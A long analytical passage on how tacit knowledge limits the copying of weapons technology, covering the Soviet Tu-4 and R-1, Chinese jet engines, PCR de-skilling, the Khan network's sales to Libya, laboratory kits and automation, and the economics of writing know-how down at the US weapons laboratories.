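A maker with no teachers and no useful documents may still capture, steal or buy a finished example of the technology. Taking it apart to learn how to make another is called reverse engineering. The barrier argument implies that this should be difficult, because the original makers' skill does not come with the object. Yet in 1947 the Soviet Union flew a close copy of the most advanced American bomber, less than two years after Stalin ordered one. China, by contrast, had foreign jet engines to study for decades and struggled to match them.

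### What a copier can and cannot learn from an object

A working example proves that the design is sound, so the copier does not pursue ideas that could never succeed. The copier can measure the parts, see how they fit together and analyse their chemical composition. Seeing the device immediately fills some gaps in written instructions. The British builders who stood the TEA laser's capacitor on the bench would not have done so if they had seen a working laser.

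Much of the manufacturing process leaves no visible trace. Analyzing a metal part shows which elements it contains, but not necessarily how the foundry cooled it or kept out impurities. Measuring a part gives its size but not its tolerance, which is how far another part could differ in size and still work. Comparing two working parts helps a little, because any difference between them shows that at least that much variation is acceptable. The copier also cannot see the faults that the makers fixed during development, or tell which odd features were added to fix them.

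Stolen drawings fill only some of these gaps. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli, a researcher on military technology, lists tiny errors that can ruin a modern weapon, such as rinsing new welds in water with too much chloroform. A flawless component can also corrode because of the metal next to it, so checking parts one at a time would not reveal the problem.

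Even the original maker can lose the ability to make something. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli cite Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States produced in the 1980s. Making it again later took ten years and more than $90 million.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The B-29 Superfortress was the heaviest bomber yet built, with pressurised crew compartments and guns that the crew aimed remotely using analogue computers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the American programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s and received none. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed later and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them leave secretly through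 Iran but kept the aircraft.

In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber exactly and gave him two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference and flew the third to collect data and train crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every piece. About 900 factories and research institutes helped turn the results into drawings and parts.

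American units of measurement caused trouble from the start. The standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres), according to *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014), on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man. Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and could not produce it. Thicker sheet everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and thinner sheet would have weakened it. The engineers therefore worked out how strong each part had to be and chose a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet for it, keeping the aircraft within one per cent of its target weight. This work was closer to design than to copying, and it needed people who already understood aircraft structures.

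Other parts required products that Soviet industry had never made. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard to reproduce, and the gun-aiming system contained switches unknown in the Soviet Union. At the first factory, in Kazan, thousands of workers had to learn new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine because Soviet designers had a suitable one of their own. Soviet factories had built engines for years under licence from Wright, the company that made the B-29's engines. The Soviet engine had some of the same early problems as the American one, including fires. The B-29's engine might have been among the hardest parts to reproduce from a sample, so the Tu-4 is weaker evidence about copying engines than about copying airframes.

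Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part could force changes to others. Tupolev also had a personal reason to obey, since the secret police had arrested him in 1937 on absurd charges and might have treated a harmless change as treason. Some suppliers pressed him to accept their own products, but he required them to match the American sample. He got permission for a few substitutions, such as Soviet cannon in place of the machine guns.

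The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, and three of them appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers at first hoped these were the three captured bombers, but a passenger version also flew past, which ruled that out. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29 first went into combat.

Tupolev copied the aircraft without advice from anyone at Boeing, so the case counts against the strong version of the barrier argument, at least for a country with an established aircraft industry. The Soviet Union had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s. It is unclear how much time the captured aircraft saved, because Tupolev was already working on a comparable bomber and nobody knows when he would have finished it. That bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

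### The V-2 rocket and the Sidewinder missile

The Soviet Union copied the V-2, Germany's ballistic missile, with help from some of the people who had built it. Soviet forces took over the area around the main V-2 factory, near Nordhausen, in July 1945. The Americans had already removed parts for about a hundred rockets, and the chief designer, Wernher von Braun, had surrendered to them with many of his senior staff. Soviet engineers gathered what was left and hired German specialists to help them reconstruct the drawings and restart production. In October 1946 the Soviet authorities forcibly moved many of these specialists to the Soviet Union. A year later Soviet and German staff launched V-2s there, and in October 1948 Soviet engineers successfully launched the R-1, a copy made in Soviet factories.

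The Germans could explain what a part did and how they had made it, but they could not supply materials that Soviet industry did not produce. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who worked on the copy, recalled in his memoirs that the rocket contained 86 kinds of steel, of which Soviet industry could match only 32. Copying the rocket took a little over three years from the Soviet arrival at Nordhausen, slightly longer than the time between the first B-29 landing and the Tu-4's first flight. Soviet engineers knew much more about bombers than about large rockets when they started, so the longer time does not mean that the Germans contributed little.

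Copying the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking air-to-air missile, was a smaller task. By the usual account, a Taiwanese fighter hit a Chinese MiG-17 with one in September 1958, during the crisis over Jinmen, and the missile lodged in the aircraft without exploding. China eventually passed it to the Soviet Union, which had a close copy, the K-13, in service by the early 1960s. The Sidewinder had few moving parts, and Soviet engineers had already built air-to-air missiles with a different guidance system. The captured missile may not have been their only source. Ron Westrum, a historian of the Sidewinder, has written that a Swedish air force colonel who spied for Moscow also supplied plans.

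### Chinese jet engines before 2020

Much of a fighter engine's performance depends on how its makers treated the metal. The turbine blades spin in gas hot enough to melt ordinary alloys, so makers of advanced engines cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, with fine cooling passages inside. A copier can cut a blade open and measure the passages, but can't tell from them how the foundry grew the crystal or how many blades it had to discard.

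China began by copying complete Soviet engines. Two of the copies, the WP-6 and WP-7, had service lives of less than 100 hours, according to Alpha Defense's *The Dragon's Combustion Chamber* (2026). Alpha Defense thinks the work taught Chinese factories assembly, foundry work and basic quality control, but nothing about design or materials science. This is probably too sweeping, but it fits the history of the WS-6, an ambitious engine of China's own design that it began in the 1970s and gave up in 1983.

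China also had access to Rolls-Royce engines in the 1970s. After the Cold War it bought a licence to build Russia's Su-27 fighter, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it and to make key materials. In 2004 China broke off the agreement and set out to build its own version. Gilli and Gilli report that the Chinese engines for this version at one point needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. China had working Russian engines to examine, but the Russian training seems to have covered the aircraft more than its engines, which China continued to import.

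Heavy spending did not solve the problem quickly either. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 the engine intended for its J-20 stealth fighter exploded in a ground test, and in 2018 an anonymous source said engineers had still not found the main cause of the engine's problems.

### Has complexity made imitation harder?

Gilli and Gilli use the Chinese case to argue that advanced weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. They reason that an imitator saves time and money only if it can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and acquire the know-how before the weapon is obsolete. They argue that growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

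A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of components. The know-how has also spread across more people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. A spy or defector from a team of that size could provide only a small part of what is needed to copy the aircraft. British veterans of Los Alamos faced the same problem, as they could not bring home all of the project's collective tacit knowledge.

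According to the article, civilian industry has also become less useful to those copying weapons. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan had superb electronics and decades of experience building weapons with the United States, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

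Gilli and Gilli's main comparison is between China's stealth fighter and Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German gunnery was about as accurate as British, with 2.3 per cent of shells hitting their targets compared with 2.45 per cent. China had far more foreign help and stole about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli rated it below the American F-22 of 2005.

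Two cases cannot establish a trend over 150 years, and Germany had advantages that China lacked. The German company Krupp already made better armour plate than its British rival, and Germany's chemical industry helped its navy develop better propellants. Germany may have caught up quickly because its industry was already close to Britain's level, not only because battleships were simpler. The case of the Japanese fighter suggests that a strong general industry is no longer enough.

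The F-22 has been treated as a test of whether a country can easily copy its own weapon. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and a 2017 study put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion. However, much of that cost could be for new tooling and suppliers, so the figure does not measure lost skill.

Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, raised several objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He noted that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thought precision-guided munitions were a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. He also said that the article he was criticizing leaves out export controls and patents, which may hold China back even where its engineers have the skill. States that sell weapons increasingly agree to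 share production, and Farley suspected that this spreads technology more effectively than hacking.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), arguing that the F-22 was also largely an improvement on existing technology, with stealth developed from the F-117's and an engine developed from those of the 1970s. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also implies that China's main problem was a lack of accumulated experience with components such as engines. In a second part of the reply, they stressed how slowly stealth had spread, even though a Soviet physicist published the basic explanation in 1962. *International Security*, which published the original article, also published an exchange with two other critics, *Correspondence* (2019) by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues.

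### Chinese engines in 2025 and 2026

The WS-15, the engine that exploded in 2015, has since reached production. A J-20 prototype first flew with two WS-15s on 29 June 2023, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023). The first production aircraft with the engine flew on 27 December 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud in *Китай направи пробив*, which relied on Military Watch Magazine. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A in the yellow primer that Chinese factories use before delivery.

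19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) describes the aircraft as entering service and cites estimates that its WS-15 engine is more powerful than the F-22's. Outsiders have not measured the engine's thrust and know little about its reliability. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* notes that its time between overhauls, the weakness of earlier Chinese engines, is still uncertain.

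Trud's account of the last obstacle fits the idea of a hidden process. According to the account, the main difficulty late in development was making high-quality single-crystal blades and powder-metal discs in large numbers. Chinese engineers could already build engines that flew, but they still had to learn to make every blade as good as the best ones.

In 2019, Gilli and Gilli quoted a claim that there was "no fundamental solution" to the engine's problems, which looks too pessimistic given these results. Their broader argument, that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, has held up better. They did not say that China would fail, and the WS-15 arrived about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. For jet engines, the record supports the weak version of the barrier argument, that tacit knowledge slows copying, but not the strong version, that it prevents copying.

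### When copying works

The cases differ in several ways at once, so the table can only suggest which conditions matter.

| Object | Copier's industry | Original makers helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | Close to the maker's, ahead in armour | No | Matched in three to five years |
| B-29 | Experienced with large bombers, weak in electronics and plastics | No | Flew in under three years |
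| V-2 | Little experience with large rockets | Yes | Flew in just over three years |
| Sidewinder | Experienced with air-to-air missiles | No | In service within a few years |
| Su-27 engines | Experienced with older Soviet engines | Apparently little | Early copies very unreliable |

Copying works best when the copier's industry is close in capability to the original maker's, because the copier can then fill many of the gaps itself. Tupolev succeeded because his engineers could judge which thickness of metal would work, and because Soviet industry already had a suitable engine.

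People who worked on the original hardware matter most when those copying it are new to the field, as with the V-2. Their help is limited if they know only part of the work or if local factories cannot make the materials. A supplier that sells a complete plant and stays to support it can remove more of these difficulties than a captured object can.

Objects made by processes that can't be seen in the finished product are the hardest to copy, even for a rich state with many examples. The same limit may apply to distillation, in which developers train one AI model on another's outputs without seeing how the other model was built.

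How much these conditions slow the spread of dangerous technologies also depends on how good the copy has to be. Gilli and Gilli studied fighters that have to survive against the best in the world, and a few loose screws can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A state that wants a basic missile or a crude bomb can accept a much worse copy. Farley classed ballistic missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons among the technologies that spread mainly when governments choose to spend money on them. That is plausible for basic missiles, but the early Soviet and British programmes suggest that nuclear weapons are harder to build than this implies.

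## Equipment, kits and turnkey plants that replace skill

De-skilling means that a task demands less skill because equipment, kits, services or software now do part of it. A country that copies a jet engine has to find out how its makers cast the blades, but an airline can buy the engine without knowing this because the makers have already done the casting. Some analysts of biological weapons think that de-skilling is steadily removing the tacit knowledge barrier. In the nuclear field, a Pakistani metallurgist tried to sell Libya a complete uranium enrichment plant.

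### How PCR became a routine purchase

PCR, a method of copying DNA that once relied on a technician with "golden hands", shows how equipment can replace skill. Kary Mullis had the idea in the early 1980s at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company, which published the first study to mention it in 1985, according to Helm and Zawilak's *Polymerase Chain Reaction (PCR)*. In each round, a technician heats the sample to separate the two strands of DNA, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the ends of the stretch being copied. An enzyme then builds a new partner for each strand. Each round at best doubles the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion.

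At first, the heat destroyed the enzyme, so the technician had to add more in every round. She also had to time each step and move the tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures. With three steps in each of 30 rounds, she had about 90 chances to make a mistake.

Experienced PCR users knew where runs went wrong, and designers dealt with those faults one at a time. They switched to an enzyme that survives the heat, so one dose lasts for the whole run. They also built the thermal cycler, which heats and cools a metal block on a set schedule. Morrison writes in *Polymerase Chain Reaction* that PCR came into widespread use when efficient thermal cyclers became available. Suppliers also began to sell master mixes, which contain most of the ingredients in the right proportions.

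A grant summary on Grantome describes how companies packaged PCR within a few years of its invention as an easy-to-use "black box", a device that people can use without understanding what happens inside it. Dennis writes that nobody needs to have studied under Mullis to use PCR today, and that some training on the laboratory's own machine is enough. Particle accelerators have also become easier to obtain and use since the early ones at Berkeley, which relied on sealing wax. A company can now buy one for industrial work such as making computer chips.

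The user still needs some skill. Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic workers who used PCR. They found a stable product in many settings and a "highly flexible and often problematic procedure" in others. Contamination is a persistent problem because the reaction copies a trace of stray DNA as readily as the intended sample. Good-practice guidance from the Royal College of Pathologists therefore covers how to handle master mixes and choose controls, samples with a known answer that show whether a run has worked. Eppendorf's *PCR workflows quality enhancement through standardization* also lists good pipetting technique, the skill of measuring and moving small amounts of liquid. Eppendorf sells equipment that makes pipetting easier, so it has a commercial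 reason to stress the difficulty.

The rest of the skill has moved to the supplier, whose staff have to produce a pure enzyme, build a block that heats every tube equally and test each batch. A laboratory that buys their products depends on them for deliveries and repairs. For PCR this rarely matters, because the laboratory can legally buy the same things from several other companies.

### The Khan network and Pakistan

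Abdul Qadeer Khan came closer than anyone to being a commercial supplier of nuclear weapons technology. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium that a bomb needs from the heavier kind. One machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant connects many of them in groups called cascades.

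Khan took documents home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and Dutch prosecutors later could not recover any of them, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He had also worked among the people developing the centrifuges, so Pakistan gained some of their practical experience. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after his return, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

His laboratory then moved from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, an adapted German design that spins twice as fast, which left him with surplus P-1 parts. According to Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), he began to export centrifuge components through many of the channels he had used to import them, and his network later sold enrichment equipment and bomb designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

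Dennis thinks China's reported gift of a bomb design and enriched uranium had a "minimal effect" on how fast Pakistan built its own bomb. He does not estimate how long Pakistan would have taken without the gift, so his claim is hard to check. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, Khan sold the Chinese design information on to Libya.

### What Libya bought and what it assembled

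The fullest record of Libya's purchases is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The official who met him turned him down because the work would require more skilled people and industry than Libya had. Libya tried again between 1989 and 1991 and received drawings and some parts, but felt Khan's information was not worth what it had paid. UN sanctions then disrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment sat in storage in Dubai.

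In 1995 Libya went back to the network. Its final order was for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges (which the inspectors call the L-2) and all the equipment to run them. In *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes this as essentially a turnkey system, a complete plant delivered ready to run. It would have cost between $100 million and $200 million and produced enough uranium for several weapons a year.

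| Purchase | What arrived | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium conversion plant, 1986 | A modular plant from a Japanese company | Assembled part of it and never ran it |
| L-1 centrifuges, 1997 | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more | Tested one successfully by October 2000, completed no cascade |
| L-2 centrifuges, from 2000 | Two machines, then large quantities of parts without the rotating ones | Had no complete plant to run |
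| Uranium gas, 2000 and 2001 | About two tonnes | Said it used none in its tests |
| Bomb design documents, 2001 or 2002 | Papers on design and manufacture | Said it did no work on them |

The Khan network spread the manufacturing among companies in several countries, and a Malaysian firm made many of the aluminium components. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that the network seems to have struggled to find a workshop for the steel rotating parts, which are harder to make. Libya had also ordered its own manufacturing centre, which would have needed skilled machinists.

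Authorities stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China* in October 2003, and Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Another part of the order turned up in September 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, when South African police found 11 containers meant for Libya. Inside was the plant's processing equipment, a steel structure two storeys high. Libya therefore never received the complete plant, so its experience cannot show whether unskilled staff could have made such a plant work.

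The 20 assembled L-1 machines are better evidence. Their makers had already done the delicate assembly work, yet Libyan staff needed more than three years to complete a successful test of one. They then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. No cascade was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

### Why Libya made so little progress

Dennis's explanation is that Libya lacked people who could use what it bought. He asks where the skill to build a bomb would have come from, and whether Khan was going to set up an outpost of the Pakistani weapons complex in Libya. He argues that even with the whole package, Libya would have been "held hostage by its supplier" for the skills to assemble a weapon. He adds that Khan could have sold Libya slightly defective equipment without the Libyans noticing.

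Braut-Hegghammer's research supports Dennis on the shortage of people. She calls the manpower for the enrichment plant "sorely lacking", and cites inspectors who thought in late 2003 that Libya was still three to four years from starting the plant. The inspectors also concluded that the country could not design or manufacture the components of a weapon. But she initially thought the problem was easier to solve than he did. According to the published notes of a 2012 talk, she thought Libya could have overcome several of its difficulties relatively quickly. She also wrote that the network was allegedly preparing to help with them, so Dennis's idea of a Pakistani outpost was not entirely far-fetched.

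Her later work is more pessimistic. The head of the programme and one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons told her that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold, but in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* she calls that estimate clearly unrealistic. She puts most of the blame on the Libyan state. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she explains that Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, which left nobody able to plan or check a complicated project. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its boxes for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. At the Soviet-built research reactor, sand clogged the cooling pipes.

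This explains Libya's reported failure to build a working centrifuge, which a simple shortage of expertise does not. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians develop centrifuges from the early 1980s until he left in 1992, but by Libya's account they never produced one that worked. The inspectors found this account "not inconsistent" with their evidence, a weaker verdict than "consistent", because few documents survived. The expert may not have been very good. But if the account is right, years of personal contact were not enough in a country where scientists did not turn up and equipment was not repaired.

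Libya's general weakness also limited how much skill it could replace by buying equipment. A thermal cycler saves a lot of work, but it needs a laboratory with steady electricity, clean water and someone to call when it breaks. A centrifuge needs all of these and much more.

Money and motivation are further explanations. The regime's interest in the bomb rose and fell, and from the 1990s some officials wanted to trade the programme for better relations with the West. Braut-Hegghammer argues that neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made nuclear weapons his top priority, according to a summary by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Dennis's account is therefore correct but incomplete, since the lack of skilled people was partly a result of how Gaddafi ran the country.

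Iran bought from the same network and got much further. Albright and Hinderstein, who studied the network at a Washington research institute, think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan's help. That can't be tested, and some countries did develop centrifuges independently. Iran's engineers could work out why their machines were destroying themselves, whereas Libya's struggled to run machines that arrived assembled. Purchased equipment seems to have helped more where the buyer already had more skill.

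### Kits and laboratory services in biology

Biologists can buy skill in several forms. A kit contains measured ingredients and instructions for one procedure. A DNA synthesis company makes a molecule to a sequence the customer sends. Contract laboratories run experiments for a fee. In a cloud laboratory, the customer sends instructions through software and robots do the work. In each case, someone still has to know how to do the job, but that person works for the supplier.

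The de-skilling claim is that equipment, kits and turnkey plants reduce the expertise and infrastructure needed to make a weapon, perhaps enough for untrained groups to succeed. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces this view to the 1980s and says that analysts have repeated it for each new technology, including DNA synthesis and CRISPR gene editing. She objects that these analysts usually look at only one early stage of the work. A group that can order what it needs for that stage still has to carry out all the others and make them work together.

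Export controls force a covert programme to buy what it can get from many suppliers, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the pieces may be incompatible or badly suited to the task. The programme then has to do more experiments, which expose other gaps in its knowledge. New tools also require new skills. Someone using a cloud laboratory has to give it exact instructions and recognise a result that makes no sense. Similarly, PCR users stopped worrying about the enzyme but still had to worry about stray DNA.

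A simple calculation shows why both sides can be partly right. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the project is about 3 per cent. A service that makes one stage certain doubles this to about 6 per cent, which is still low. If services made three stages certain, the chance would rise to 25 per cent. Real stages are not independent, and nobody knows the true figures, but each new product or service could make little difference even if all of them together make a large one.

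The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo worked before most of these services existed, so their failures do not show how large the combined effect is or what a similar group could do with them today.

Some people also doubt that routine laboratory work was ever that difficult. *Tacit Knowledge*, by the policy writer Abi Olvera, describes pipetting as a skill that some students attempt more than fifty times before they succeed. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and some knowledge of the instrument are enough to pipette most solutions. The reader also thought that Aum had been unusually incompetent. An online comment is weak evidence, but the reader's point about difficulty is plausible for common tasks, because university courses teach them and companies turn them into kits.

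### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots could in principle replace manual skill more completely than kits can. Olvera explains that engineers can tune an automated system, over many attempts, to reproduce adjustments that experienced scientists make without thinking, such as how fast to draw up a particular liquid. Pharmaceutical companies and well-funded research laboratories already use such systems. But each system is built around particular procedures, and experts must calibrate it again for a new one. A beginner with access to the robots would therefore still need those experts for a new task.

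She does not expect this to last. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose robots would eventually make laboratory expertise much easier to transfer, though these forecasts have no dates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing in 2026, asks for more evidence about what scientists can do with new tools and where they get stuck. The most useful test of the de-skilling claim would give beginners an automated laboratory and a task it had not been set up for. Neither she nor Olvera cites such a test.

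An outside laboratory also has to agree to do the work. Olvera argues that no legitimate automated laboratory would perform the steps that turn ordered DNA into something dangerous. She adds in a note that this assumes proper regulation, and that the rules are not yet in place. Because the supplier already has the skill, the obstacle for a customer is the supplier's willingness to help, which makes checks on customers and their orders more important. Khan's network was so alarming largely because its customers faced no such checks.

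### When a purchase removes the barrier

PCR had an enormous legal market in research, forensics and, as The Scientist's *The History and Evolution of PCR* describes, COVID-19 testing. Laboratories worldwide ran much the same procedure, so suppliers could learn where it failed, and sales paid for the engineering. Competition gave companies a strong reason to make products that beginners could use. Under these conditions, buying a product can replace years of practice, at least for the part of the task that is the same everywhere.

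A rare task with no legal market has none of these advantages. Few people have done it, so nobody has a long list of common faults to design out, and no company can expect to recover the cost of making it easy. Buyers cannot compare products openly or sue a dishonest seller. Khan had only a handful of customers, and the largest was still waiting for rotors when it abandoned its program. A rich government could pay for the engineering itself, so the lack of a market protects much better against small groups than against states.

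Most rare projects include some common tasks, and products that companies developed for hospitals and universities help a weapon maker with those. The weapon maker still needs skill for the unusual tasks and for connecting the stages. General-purpose robots would change this if they could carry out an unfamiliar procedure without experts to calibrate them. Their makers could recover the cost from thousands of ordinary customers, so the low demand for the weapon maker's particular procedure would no longer matter.

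## What makes people write know-how down

Companies could afford to turn PCR into a kit because they had many customers. Some economists similarly argue that people write down what they know when enough others will use it to justify the effort. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) set out this view in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as "the skeptical economist's guide to 'tacit knowledge'". If they are right, part of the tacit knowledge barrier comes from the cost of writing things down, and that part will shrink as the cost falls.

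### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes Cowan and colleagues' argument in detail. Like Collins, they distinguish knowledge that can't be written down from knowledge that merely hasn't been, and they think economists often confuse the two. They set the first kind aside as "not very interesting", presumably because cost makes no difference to it. They think whether anyone writes down the second kind depends on "the perceived costs and benefits".

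Cowan and colleagues also describe groups that have a written source, or codebook, but know it so well that nobody opens it. An observer who sees these experts working without a manual may wrongly conclude that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues think many studies of tacit knowledge make this mistake. In such a group, a newcomer could learn a good deal from the right textbook, if someone named it. An unopened codebook cannot easily explain what happened at the Soviet anthrax plant in Stepnogorsk, where trained biotechnologists had extensive protocols and still needed the designers' help.

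In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) reply that Cowan and colleagues blur the difference between knowing facts about the world and having a skill. They argue that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original characteristics. They also reject the assumption that codification is always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox. In its early attempts to manage knowledge, the company recorded how it thought its staff should work but ignored what they did in practice, which later proved vital.

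The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A manual may not exist because it would cost too much to write, and if someone did write it, its readers could still need practice or a teacher because of the losses that Johnson and colleagues describe.

### A rule for when writing pays

A simple rule illustrates the economists' argument. It is worth writing the knowledge down if

N × (T − R) > F

where N is the number of people who will need to learn it before it is out of date, T is the cost of teaching each of them in person, R is the cost of each learning from the document, and F is the cost of writing it. R includes any practice or coaching that readers still need.

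Suppose that teaching someone in person takes 100 hours, learning from a document takes 40, and writing the document takes 400. The document saves 60 hours per learner, so at least seven people must learn from it to recover the time spent writing it. If readers needed as much coaching as people without the document, it would save no time and would not be worth writing, however many people used it.

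Bessen's *The Two Faces of Innovation* builds a formal model on the same idea. He adds that teaching costs rise faster than the number of students, because a teacher has to find and correct each student's mistakes separately. This strengthens the case for writing know-how down when there are many learners. In his model, firms codify or standardise their knowledge only if the market is large enough for them to recover the cost, so people learn a young technology mainly through personal instruction. The TEA laser and the cyclotron both spread this way.

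The result also depends on how fast the knowledge changes and on what the writer could lose by sharing it. The table uses the same invented figures.

| Situation | Hours saved | Cost in hours | Worth writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five learners | 300 | 400 | No |
| Twenty learners | 1,200 | 400 | Yes |
| Four learners a year, method changes every year | 240 | 400 | No |
| Twenty learners, 10 per cent chance of a leak costing 10,000 hours | 1,200 | 1,400 | No |

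In the third case, twenty people would learn the skill over five years, but each version of the document would serve only four of them. Revising an old document may be cheaper than writing a new one, but Kimble warns that keeping a codebook consistent is a continuing expense, especially in a new field whose terms have not settled. The weapon designer who gave up on his classified textbook had this problem.

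Secrecy gives people less reason to write know-how down, because fewer people are allowed to read the document and it might leak. A company or laboratory that fears losing its advantage faces a similar risk, since a rival can copy a document more easily than an employee's skill. It also has no reason to value the time a document would save its rivals. The British universities building TEA lasers might have saved months between them by sharing a good set of instructions, but whichever university wrote the instructions would have done all the work and helped its competitors.

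The theory is hard to test because almost any decision looks rational if researchers can assume whatever perceived costs and benefits would explain it. Historians could test it better by finding a case where the costs or benefits changed for outside reasons and checking whether people began to write more or less.

### The weapons laboratories after testing stopped

The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 was such a change. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) explains that newcomers at Los Alamos had learned weapons work by helping to design and fire tests. Preparing one test could take from six months to five years, and several were always under way, so the laboratory trained people as part of its ordinary work. When testing stopped, the laboratory lost this way of teaching just as many of the teachers were approaching retirement.

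McNamara, an anthropologist, spent six years doing research at Los Alamos, and her later study *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) describes how the laboratories tried to save what the designers knew. Los Alamos worked with IBM and Xerox on electronic archives. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, videotaped groups of experts talking about their old projects and made the transcripts searchable. McNamara watched one retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test. "This is all in my head," he said. His notes were for people without test experience, who might not know what could have distorted the data.

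The simple rule does not predict this burst of writing. From 1993 to 1996 Los Alamos hired only about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left, so it had few new people to teach. But the rule assumes that a teacher will always be available. Once the experts have gone, anyone without a document has to rediscover what they knew, which can take far longer than being taught. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will need the knowledge later, and that rediscovering it would take 10,000 hours without a document and 2,000 with one. The expected saving is 800 hours, twice the time spent writing in the earlier example, even though nobody may ever read the document.

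With that correction, the economic theory fits much of what followed. None of the three laboratories committed to a comprehensive programme, and individual experts often struggled to get money for their archives. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* attributes this mainly to the laboratories' current work on the stockpile, which seemed more urgent than a possible future loss. Some people also doubted that the laboratories still needed the full range of design and testing skills.

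Secrecy discouraged the weapons laboratories from writing know-how down, as the theory predicts. A complete database of weapons knowledge would have helped spies as well as new American designers, and in 1999 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that it would be "the most attractive nuclear espionage target ever developed". Los Alamos was already in trouble over security, and the laboratories never created the database.

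McNamara interprets the experts' archiving partly as an attempt to show that their knowledge still mattered after computer simulation and small experiments had replaced the tests. Some admitted that the technology they were recording was already becoming obsolete.

She doubts that the archives could have preserved the old skill anyway. A memo written for a test made sense to the people preparing that test, but a later reader lacks the context. Hundreds of people might work on one test, and she is confident that nobody ever understood all of it. Much of the knowledge was therefore collective, and individual accounts would not have recreated it.

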